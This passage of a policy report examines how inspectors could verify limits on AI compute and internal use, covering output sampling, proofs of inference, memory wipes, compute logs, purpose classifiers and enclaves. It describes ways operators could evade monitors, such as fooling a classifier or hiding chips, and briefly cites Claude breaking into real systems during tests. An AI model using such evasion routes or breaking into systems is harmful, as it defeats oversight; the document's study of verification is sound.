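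The inspectors then choose some records at random, after the owner has committed to all of them without knowing which would be picked. The owner must load the chosen records and the approved model into a set of machines with no outside connection. These machines check the fingerprints, rerun the model and compare the result with what the tap recorded. The inspectors learn only what the parties agreed beforehand to disclose, which could be as little as whether the result matched.

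Cankaya also assumes that neither state will trust a chip the other has made, even after inspecting it. Several very simple devices from different supply chains would therefore compute the same fingerprints, so that if one were corrupted, its results would differ from the others'. Guards, cameras and sensors would watch for tampering. The monitoring hardware should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and it should fit existing data centres, because new chips take years to design and make. The proposal is a working draft, which Cankaya published partly so that experts in other fields would find its mistakes.

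Rerunning the same model on the same input may not reproduce the original output exactly, even if the operator has been honest. Chips store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a machine keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

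Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists several things that change such results in practice, including how many requests the chips process together. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally likely. Every later token is then based on different text. Most services add to the problem by deliberately picking among the likely tokens with some randomness.

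DiFR ("divergence from reference") compares outputs despite this noise. The checker reruns the model with the same random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. At each position, the checker feeds in the recorded text up to that point, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison, and measures how far the recorded token is from the one the reference copy would have picked. An approved model should produce a few small deviations, and a different model should produce many more and larger ones. TOPLOC, which Solberg also describes, instead compares compact fingerprints of the numbers inside the model while it runs. Both methods give statistical evidence, so the parties have to agree on how much deviation to allow.

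Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a system that combines network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but gives no results. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a test that may show more about whether such systems can withstand a determined opponent. It has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

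### How many samples are enough

Inspectors need to rerun surprisingly few outputs to find a large violation. If a fraction f of the recorded outputs came from an undeclared model, the chance that n independent random samples include at least one of them has the same form as the chance of success in repeated attempts:

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 1% and n is 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The result does not depend on the size of the site, so 300 samples work as well at a site with 100,000 chips as at one with 1,000, provided the undeclared share is the same. If the inspectors drew 300 samples every day for a week and the share stayed at 1%, the chance of missing every undeclared output would be below one in a billion.

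The invented facility produces 10 million tokens a second, so it could rerun 300 replies of 1,000 tokens each in 0.03 seconds at full capacity. The inspectors could therefore check many more. They would probably want to detect shares much smaller than 1% of the site's output, since 1% is about 8.6 million replies a day. A 95% chance of detecting a share f requires roughly 3/f samples. For a share of 0.001%, that is about 300,000 samples a day, which the site could rerun in 30 seconds.

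The formula assumes that the record is complete, that the inspectors choose at random, and that the owner can't predict their choice. Inspectors can't sample traffic that bypasses the taps, however many records they rerun. The formula also assumes that the comparison flags every undeclared output in the sample. It might miss some if the undeclared model were closely related to the approved one, such as a lightly fine-tuned copy. If it flagged only half of them, the chance of detection with 300 samples would fall from 95% to 78%.

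False alarms are a bigger obstacle to finding small violations. Suppose one honest output in 1,000 fails the comparison because of numerical noise or a hardware fault:

| Undeclared share of outputs | Samples for a 95% chance of catching one | Undeclared outputs expected in the sample | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 | 30 |
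| 0.001% | 300,000 | 3 | 300 |

In the bottom row, the inspectors would be looking for three real violations among about 300 innocent mismatches. The daily number of innocent mismatches would vary by about 17 in either direction, so three more would not stand out. Running more samples then helps less than making the comparison more exact or investigating each mismatch until its cause is clear.

Cankaya takes this problem seriously because either of two mistakes could ruin an agreement. If inspectors treat every software bug as cheating, the parties will soon be making false accusations against each other, but if owners can explain away every mismatch as a malfunction, the checks won't deter anyone. The parties would need to test the system first to learn what ordinary errors look like, then agree on a series of further disclosures that ends with either a technical explanation or a finding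 of malice.

Inspectors do have one advantage, because a state that secretly breaks the agreement must avoid detection every time, and a single confirmed violation could expose it. Deterrence works when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds what the cheater hopes to gain. Modest sampling might therefore be enough if the penalty is severe, but only if inspectors can trace a mismatch to its cause.

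### Chip time that no output explains

Even if every recorded output matched the approved model, some of the chips would be unaccounted for. Suppose the taps at the invented facility record 6 million tokens a second, all of them genuine, but the site could have produced 10 million. Inspectors can't tell by recomputing the outputs whether the other 40% of the chips were idle or doing something that produced no recorded output.

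A proof of work fills this gap by comparing the declared work with the site's capacity. In the version that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes, inspectors estimate how much computing the recorded requests should have taken, for instance by rerunning some and timing them. They then check that this accounts for nearly all the computing the servers could have done. A proof of memory makes the same comparison for storage. If the declared model and the records of its conversations should fill nearly all the memory, little room remains for anything else.

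The 95% threshold comes from a judgement about hidden data centres. The author thinks a state might conceal about 5% of its computing power from foreign intelligence, so pushing undeclared use at monitored sites well below 5% would bring less and less benefit. On the invented site, 5% is 5,000 chips, which by the earlier arithmetic could run up to 10,000 agents.

Reaching 95% would take very accurate estimates of how much computing each request needs. How fast a chip produces text depends on how long the conversations are, how many requests it handles at once and how well the engineers have tuned the software. If inspectors overestimated the computing needed per request by 10%, they could overlook thousands of chips, and if they underestimated it, they would accuse an honest operator. Demand also varies by hour, so the parties would need a rule for quiet periods. They might require the owner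 to switch off idle chips under observation or run a task on them whose completion inspectors can verify.

Memory wipes prevent a server from accumulating data from undeclared work over days or weeks. The owner overwrites the memory, proves to the inspectors that nothing has survived, and then reloads the approved model. For the proof, the inspectors send a starting number, from which the machine calculates a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones, until they fill the memory. The inspectors then ask for the values at random locations and allow only a very short time for the reply. A machine that had discarded some values to keep other data would have to recalculate them and could not reply in time.

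Amodo has tried this, and samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports the results. The security condition is

q < γ,

where q is the number of calculations the machine can do before the time limit and γ is the smallest number it would need to rebuild a missing value. The main processor managed 40.9 million calculations a second. With a limit of one millisecond, q is 40,900, so Amodo set γ at 65,536, the next power of two.

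This protection takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to compute many intermediate values that it can't use as final ones. A straightforward version would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes), with an average of more than 2,000 calculations for each value stored. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces and filling them in parallel made the process far faster. samdorey estimates that wiping one GB200 compute tray, a newer and larger Nvidia unit, would take 43 minutes if it had no disks. With its 15 terabytes of disk storage, it could take more than 24 hours.

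The disks are slow because they reach their advertised speeds only in short bursts. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive initially wrote at the advertised 4,000 megabytes a second, but slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged around 160 megabytes a second over the full terabyte. Both GB200 figures are extrapolated from tests on smaller hardware, and Amodo corrected an earlier set that left out part of the security requirement. Writing to several disks at once or keeping the disks outside the monitored trays might help.

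A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of the site's time, not counting the challenges and the reloading of the model, and an owner might accept that. But the stronger check described above calls for a wipe every few minutes, and a single wipe currently takes several times longer than that. Wipes therefore seem more useful for occasionally clearing whatever has built up in memory than as the main barrier to undeclared work. Network switches and other equipment also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

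### A proof instead of a rerun

Recomputation requires someone to run the approved model again, so the checking machines need a copy of the weights, which a developer worried about theft may refuse to provide. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. For inference, the statement is roughly that the weights with a given fingerprint produce this output from this input. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a second option, in case they mature enough to replace the sealed checking machines.

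Until recently, proving which model produced a text was very slow. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a large Llama model. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens a second from the same model on a single H100 GPU, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

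Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes a system Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. The provider first commits to the weights by publishing a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal them. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider can then produce a proof for a request of up to 1,024 tokens. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds using 24 threads or 21 seconds using one. The checker needs neither the weights nor an AI chip.

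Making a proof takes much more computing than running the model. Help Net Security reports an overhead of about 72 times per chip on average and about 94 times under the heaviest load, compared with vLLM, widely used software for running models. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* specifies that the comparison is with the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Chips process prompts faster than they generate replies, so the multiple for replies could be somewhat lower.

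An overhead of 70 to 95 times rules out proving every reply, but inspectors need proofs for only a random sample, and the sampling formula applies here too. If the owner of the invented facility had to prove 300,000 randomly chosen replies a day, this would use at most roughly 3% of the site's capacity, and 300 a day would use almost none. These figures assume the same overhead for the invented model, which has about thirty times as many active parameters as Maverick.

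The 1,024-token limit is a more serious restriction for research agents. The programming requests in the benchmark described earlier average about 27,000 tokens, or 26 times the limit. Part of the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length, so the computation needed for a longer proof could grow faster than the number of tokens.

FlashProve also proves less than its main purpose suggests. Solberg, who built a competing system, explains that by default each proof checks only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Solberg has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but Ticong also reports that the main benchmark checked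 one token per request and that the more flexible policy gives weaker assurance.

Another difficulty is that the proof covers an altered version of the model. Cryptographic proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, because of the same rounding differences that complicate recomputation, so FlashProve replaces the model with one that computes in integers. When Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies produced by ordinary software, none matched the integer model's preferred token at every position. To prove its replies exactly, an owner would have to serve customers the integer version.

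The conversion changes the fingerprint, so inspectors would then have to link the converted version to the certificate. They could do this by rerunning the conversion or watching the owner do it. Without that link, a proof cannot establish that the certified model produced a reply.

Solberg's system, Sable, makes the opposite compromise. It proves a complete reply of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices and the decision to stop. On one GPU, proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model than Maverick, took 92.5 seconds and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights completely. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public. Its integer version of Qwen2.5 also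 picks the same most likely token as the original only 86.3% of the time, although the integer versions of two newer Qwen models score within two points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Anthropic lists further limits. Infobae reports that FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and that the time taken to make a proof might reveal something about the weights. The fast program that checks proofs has no formal guarantee, though it has agreed with a slower, formally verified one in every test. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) adds that the proof comes after the reply, so a customer could act on a tampered answer before anyone noticed. This delay matters less for an agreement between states, where inspectors would be examining past records.

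Despite these restrictions, zero-knowledge proofs have sped up enough to be a realistic part of future inspections. The meeting report *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen, a researcher at the University of Illinois, on how much the gap had narrowed in two years. The report calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), suggests that proofs of inference could join a "toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". The company has not said that it will use FlashProve for its Claude models, and it doesn't maintain the code.

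A proof covers only the reply the owner made it for. It doesn't show that the taps recorded every reply or that the other chips were idle, so proofs could replace rerunning samples but not accounting for chip time.

### Copies that leave the site

None of these methods can detect a copy of the certified model running at an undeclared site. The copy's traffic doesn't pass through the declared site's taps, its replies aren't sampled, and nobody asks for proofs of them. The checks at the declared site could therefore all pass, correctly, while the copy was used for AI research elsewhere.

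Inspectors would therefore need some control over where the weights are, starting when the developer saves the first usable checkpoint. If monitoring began on day 44, they would miss a copy made on day 43. They could then watch the connections and storage devices leaving the site, require the developer to declare every location that holds the weights, and check those locations. A model the size of the invented one takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so an unexplained transfer of the whole file should be noticeable on a link that normally carries text.

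Developers already have good reason to prevent copies of their models' weights from leaving, since the weights are very valuable to a thief. Ordinary security protects the owner from outsiders, but custody for an agreement must also prevent the owner from making a secret copy, so the inspectors can't rely on the owner's guards and passwords alone. Custody is impossible for open-weight models such as Kimi K2.5, which anyone may already have downloaded, so an agreement that covers them has to rely on finding the chips.

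Each method misses different things, so Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, such as taps, and three depend on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A whistleblower may know about a copy of the model at another site that no tap could have recorded, while taps keep working even if everyone who knows about a violation is too loyal or frightened to report it.

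Redundancy could raise the chance of catching a violation. If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching it, and the layers were independent, together they would catch it with probability 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98%. For a copy running at an unknown site, however, the chip features and attached devices might contribute nothing, leaving three layers with a combined chance of about 88%. The even chances are invented and probably too generous for layers whose technology nobody has built yet.

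Suppose that at the invented facility the sampled replies match the certified weights, the declared requests account for the chips' time, and no copy of the weights has left the building. The inspectors in Cankaya's design still could not tell whether a reply fixed a billing page or rewrote the learning algorithm for the owner's next model, because they receive only fingerprints of the prompts and replies, not the text.

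## Can an outsider tell what internal use is for?

To distinguish the billing page from the learning algorithm, someone has to examine the work itself, or at least good records of it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes the most detailed plan for doing this. Each AI company would log all its computing, sort the log by purpose, publish the totals and let an outside auditor check them. The resulting compute allocation report would be more useful than the invented facility's split between training and inference, because it would show how much computing went into making models more capable, whether by training them or by running them as researchers.

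Knowing what internal use is for matters even to people who mainly want to delay training. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang", in which better algorithms accumulate unused because an agreement delays training runs but not research. Capabilities could then jump when someone approves a run, and a rival could steal the methods before that happens.

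### Logging every job

Every entry in Dean and Larsen's log would give the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | Details of the work | Links to other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | The agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started in turn |
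| Customer inference | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the text feeds into training | None |
| Internal inference | An access key | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the text feeds into training | Research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, transcript | The work it monitors |

The log would include the transcript, which is the full text of the prompts and replies, unless it falls under zero data retention. Under that arrangement, the provider doesn't store what a customer sends or receives.

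An auditor may learn more about purpose from the links between entries than from the transcripts. In the earlier example, an agent spends forty rounds making a training program faster. Its transcript shows it rewriting a function, but the links lead to the tests it started on eight chips. The entries for those tests include the code and the dataset, so an auditor could see what sort of model the program trains.

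Companies own several generations of chips, so they have to convert chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. Suppose a company has equal numbers of old and new chips, and uses the new ones for research and the old ones for everything else. If a new chip is worth three old ones, research takes 75% of the computing. If the company counts it as worth two, the figure falls to 67%. Dean and Larsen therefore want the report to include the conversion ratios.

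### Where capabilities research begins

AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work centres on running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and training more capable models. It also includes any internal inference for these purposes. Dean and Larsen count work that has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes models safer. Under this rule, making inference software 20% faster counts if it also lets the company run more research agents, so an auditor doesn't have to ask why the company did it.

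Read literally, though, the rule covers almost everything. When an evaluation exposes a weakness, researchers also learn what to fix. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Elsewhere Dean and Larsen use looser wording, saying that non-capabilities research has "minimal" effects on capabilities and that safety inference has no "significant" effects. Much safety research probably has some effect on capabilities, but not a significant one, and a company under a limit would argue for the looser wording.

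Dean and Larsen concede they have no crisp definition. They think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can greatly improve capabilities with the computing it permits. That's a sensible aim for whoever writes the rule, but auditors would have to predict where a project will lead, which the project's own researchers often don't know until it ends.

Their example of a finished report has capabilities research taking 64% of a company's computing. Larsen and Dean (2026), a blog version of the proposal that the two published a day later, adds how the division might look after the company shifted computing away from such research:

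| Use of computing | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds back into capabilities | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These are illustrations and don't describe any real company. The second row covers conversations that the company later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing them. Dean and Larsen add this row to capabilities research, which gives totals of 66% before and 20% after.

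Internal inference has no row of its own in the report, although the definitions treat it as a category that includes coding agents, evaluations and reinforcement learning rollouts. The two research rows appear to include it. The report would show that 64% of the computing went to capabilities research, but not how much of that ran automated researchers and how much trained models. The log would contain that breakdown, so an agreement on automated AI research could require another row.

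Idle chips deserve close attention even though they are a small share of the total. Dean and Larsen include spares, downtime and new racks that have not yet started work in this category. In the invented facility, 7% of the chips, or 7,000, are idle. An owner who falsely reported that many chips as idle could use them to run up to 14,000 agents. Auditors would need something besides the log to rule this out, such as electricity readings or the accounting for chip time described earlier.

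### Publishing and auditing the result

Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks. It would explain how the company made its estimate, list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and give an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random with odds proportional to the computing each used.

If mislabelling were widespread, a sample of 30 would probably include an example. If a tenth of the computing in that category really went to capabilities work, the chance of at least one such project appearing in the sample would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. But readers would see only a description, and a company that had mislabelled a project would presumably describe it to match the label.

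Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the reports in a form that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that California law already requires and move on to documents that carry more liability, such as financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for a false number has a good reason to order internal checks before signing. Liability wouldn't stop executives who are willing to lie, or employees who conceal work from them. It also wouldn't stop work from gradually shifting into whichever category the limit doesn't cover, which can happen without anyone deciding to cheat.

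Lifland explains that the auditor must check both that the computing recorded in the log was divided as the company claims and that no other computing took place outside the log. Reading transcripts, even with a perfect classifier, helps only with the first check.

### What a 6% error would hide

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies a strong incentive to defeat it. They list seven kinds of attack, mostly on the logging. Of the attacks a company might slide into without outright deception, they worry most about using computing outside the company and misclassifying capabilities work. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. This is an estimate for a system that nobody has built, and they write that they are not very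 confident in any given detail of the proposal.

On the invented facility, 6% of the chips is 6,000. At two agents per chip, the limit set by arithmetic, they could run

6,000 × 2 = 12,000 agents.

If the agents kept long records, memory limits would reduce the number of agents to between 1,800 and 9,000. Twelve thousand agents running nonstop would work as many hours as about 50,000 full-time employees, but leave no chips for experiments. If a third of the hidden chips ran agents and the rest ran experiments, there would be 4,000 agents with one chip each.

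The same 6,000 chips would be poorly suited to training a new base model in secret. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would take almost two years to repeat the invented run, but only about a week to complete a post-training run 1% of that size. A 6% error therefore matters much more for limits on research and post-training than for limits on base training.

Whether auditor error is tolerable depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by roughly a year. They consider a year insufficient and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. If auditors could be wrong by six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, or 1.4 times its allowance. That is a substantial breach, but less than a third of the 66% in the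 example before the shift. A cap could still be useful despite such an error, but a ban on automated AI research could not, since thousands of agents might still be at work after a clean audit.

In these figures, the 6% is a share of all the company's computing. If it is instead 6% of the reported capabilities share, the hidden amount at a 15% cap is only 0.9% of the site, enough for 1,800 agents.

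### Human readers

The most familiar way to judge purpose is to let auditors read a sample of the records. They could also question staff and ask to see what happened to a piece of code, as a financial auditor traces an invoice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out eight principles for third-party audits of frontier developers, borrowing from industries where auditing is more mature, and calls the result a deliberately ambitious long-term vision.

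The sample does not need to be large. If 1,000 records, drawn at random in proportion to chip-hours, show that 15% of the work was on capabilities, the statistical margin is only about two percentage points either way. But at 27,000 tokens each, the average for the programming requests described earlier, those records contain about 20 million words. Reading at 250 words a minute, 17 people would need two full working weeks to finish, by which time the next report would be due. In practice they would skim, or use software to find the important passages.

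The main obstacle is secrecy, because those passages are likely to be the ones the company most wants to protect. A company might let an auditor read them under contract, especially if the auditor worked for none of its competitors. But it is hard to imagine a government letting a rival government's officials read its leading developer's research plans every two weeks.

### A classifier that releases only a verdict

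An AI classifier could read the same records inside a sealed machine and release only its conclusion. The checking machines in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* could run this classifier in addition to rerunning the approved model. To leak as little as possible, they might release a single answer for the whole sample, such as whether more than 15% was capabilities work.

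AI systems can read records on the necessary scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

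An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set of records in which Claude also had internet access, including one of the four incidents. The omission came from how Anthropic had assembled the records, so reading the others more carefully would not have corrected it. A search for purpose would also be harder, because internet access leaves web addresses that a simple program can find, but research on a new model may leave nothing so distinctive.

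A classifier doesn't have to be right about every record to estimate a share. Suppose capabilities work is a true share p of the total. The classifier recognises a fraction s of it and wrongly flags a fraction e of everything else. It will then report

m = s × p + e × (1 − p).

With p at 15%, s at 90% and e at 5%, the reported share is 17.75%. Inspectors who know the error rates can work backwards, since

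p = (m − e) / (s − e),

and recover the true 15%.

The correction fails if the owner learns to fool the classifier. Suppose researchers phrase their requests so that it detects only half of the capabilities work. The reported share drops to 11.75%, and inspectors who apply the old error rates conclude that the true figure is about 8%. Their estimate would be seven points too low, even though the classifier had performed well in testing. Both sides would probably insist on examining the classifier before accepting it, so the owner would have plenty of opportunity to practise fooling it.

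### Enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected region of a chip that runs software the machine's operator cannot read or alter. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests using enclaves to force all inference through access controls, safety filters and an audit log, which would avoid the need to collect users' conversations with the model.

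The chip uses a key the operator can't obtain to encrypt the data it sends to memory. At startup, it takes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, then signs the record of fingerprints with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the silicon. A remote inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved program. If they match, and the approved program passes every prompt through a purpose classifier, the owner can't use that chip to run the model without the classifier.

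The sealed machines read only a sample of what the owner has kept, whereas the enclave ensures that the classifier reads everything. The enclave itself doesn't determine what the work is for. Someone also has to review the program, because a chip's attestation doesn't show whether the filter is good. If the program sends text to another server, the enclave doesn't protect it there.

Companies already want enclaves, which is a great practical advantage. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use the technology to offer AI services that keep users' data private from the provider, and Nvidia's H100 has a mode that supports it. But the largest models need many chips, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is hardware auditability, meaning the ability to check that a chip does what its maker claims. Every signature ultimately depends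 on trust in the manufacturer. A regulator might accept Nvidia's word, but rival states are unlikely to trust each other's chips.

### A shared data centre for the verdicts

One answer is to do the sensitive checking in a separate building that both sides have inspected, rather than on the owner's chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a scheme in which states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They would also create a mutually verified data centre that could run computations on private data without revealing the data to either side. One option is to put this centre on neutral ground.

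The shared centre would be a natural place to run a purpose classifier. The hardware at the owner's site would record the work and encrypt a random sample. The centre would decrypt the sample, run a classifier that both states had examined, release the verdict and erase the text.

The shared centre could be small. Reading 1,000 records of 27,000 tokens with a classifier as large as the certified model would take

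(2.7 × 10^7) × 10^12 = 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

A hundred of the hypothetical facility's chips, running at 10% of their peak, would finish in 45 minutes. Two governments that distrust each other would find it much easier to watch a room for a hundred chips being built than to inspect 100,000 chips that one of them already owned. They could also accept slow or old hardware that both knew how to examine.

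But the room would receive research records from one developer after another, and a single hidden flaw could expose them all. The Oxford Martin paper bases its proposals on pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to govern even that. Its optimism about verifying data-centre rules within a few years applies to such rules in general. A classifier of purpose might be among the last parts to work, because hardware is only part of the difficulty.

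### Text that nobody keeps

Under zero data retention, transcripts are not kept, so neither human auditors nor a classifier in a shared centre can read them. This is a legitimate service, which a hospital or law firm may need before it can use a model. For these customers, Dean and Larsen's log would still contain the access key, the model, the chip-hours and the token count, but not the text.

This gap could be large. If a tenth of the customer computing after the shift in the example used zero data retention, that would be about 5% of the whole site's computing, nearly as much as the total error that Dean and Larsen hope for. Some of those customers might be fronts for the developer's own research. Auditors could check that each account belonged to a real organisation that paid its bills, and look more closely at any account whose use resembled that of research agents. In an enclave, a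 classifier could label each conversation as it happened and save only the label, which would be closer to the zero-retention promise made to customers than storing the text for later inspection.

The log has the same exception for internal inference, but the case for it is much weaker because a developer can choose to keep its own records. An agreement could require the developer to keep them, or count every internal job without a transcript as capabilities work.

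### Research bought elsewhere

If a developer moved research to an outside firm, that research would be missing from the developer's own report. Lifland writes that a rule delaying internal use of new models would have to prevent this, among other things, and also stop a developer from using its own public models to do research that it then quietly brings back inside. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report include an explicit denial of such activities, so that concealing them would require a false statement.

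Purchases on this scale would at least leave a financial trail. Twelve thousand agents producing 50 tokens a second would generate about 52 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $10 per million, those tokens would cost roughly $520,000 a day, or $190 million a year, not counting the text the agents read. An auditor with access to the accounts should notice that. Two developers might avoid the payments by doing each other's research, so the auditor would have to compare both companies' records.

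Tracing payments helps less when the result is small and valuable. A contractor could spend a modest sum on agents, then sell the developer a few pages of code and bill them as consulting. An outsider who traced the payments would find the contractor, but would have to understand the code to know what the developer had bought.

### One task, two purposes

Even a complete transcript may not show what internal use is for. Many programming jobs, like work on the faster inference software, serve both customers and research agents. A mention of a product in the prompt proves little, because the company can easily add one. The company could also divide a research project into dozens of small programming jobs that would each look ordinary alone.

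In such cases auditors would do better to follow the code than to read the request. Dean and Larsen's links show which research jobs an agent launched, and the entry for a later training run includes the code that run used. But code written for customers in March might go into a training run in June, long after the March report. Auditors would have no trouble counting the June run as capabilities work, but going back to reclassify the agent that wrote the code would be much less practical.

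Sampling is also less effective here. One reply that clearly came from an unapproved model is enough to prove a violation, but inspectors would need a pattern of ambiguous programming jobs to prove anything, and the owner could offer an innocent explanation for each job. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on the basis of ambiguous technical evidence.

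Negotiators of a nuclear test ban faced a similar problem. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to check might also spy. In early 1963, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. The article is about limits on training, but the comparison fits internal use better, because a research agent can look like a programmer working on a product, while a training run is recognisable once someone finds it.

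Some rules would avoid the most difficult distinctions. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on a company's total internal research computing. Auditors would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research, but safety research would then compete for the same limited chips. If the nine-month rule applied to all internal work, auditors wouldn't have to judge the purpose of each job under that rule either. Under both rules, they would still have to tell internal use from external use, which would require finding the false customers and the outsourced research.

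If a rule depends on purpose, the parties need to know how often a classifier misjudges purpose. Anthropic's scan can't provide that error rate, because it looked for security incidents in records that nobody had written to deceive it. A more relevant test would use pairs of nearly identical programming jobs, one for a product and one for a new model, and measure how often the classifier told them apart. A red team would then rewrite the requests to hide their purpose, and the testers would repeat the measurement. They would also have to run the test with and without the links to later jobs, since a classifier that succeeds only with the links would fail whenever the research left the site.

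## What must developers already reveal about internal use?

Classifiers, enclaves and shared data centres for determining what a model is used for are still proposals. For now, regulators rely mostly on what developers report about themselves. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both laws explicitly mention internal use. The European Union asks about it in a voluntary code of practice.

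| Rules | What developers report about internal use | Recipient | When | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration of the developer | State regulator, in confidence | Every three months; registration every two years | None |
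| EU Code of Practice | How a model is used to develop other models | EU AI Office | When the model goes on the market, then after material changes | Recommended, not required |

The two state laws are mainly concerned with preventing catastrophes, so the reports they require describe dangers more than what the models are doing.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the threshold, which closes one of the loopholes in inspecting only the base run. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, then spends 5.7 times as much on later training, roughly the ratio in Cursor's figures for Composer 2.5.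 The total is

(2 × 10^25) × (1 + 5.7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP,

so the law applies. Ordinary inference doesn't count, however much of it the developer uses.

Large developers must summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

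Automated AI research is not on that list. Developers must include it in a summary only if they think it could lead to such an incident, for instance because research agents with access to a training cluster might evade control. The owner of the hypothetical facility could move half its chips from serving customers to research, conclude that this made a catastrophe no more likely, and send the state a truthful summary without mentioning the move.

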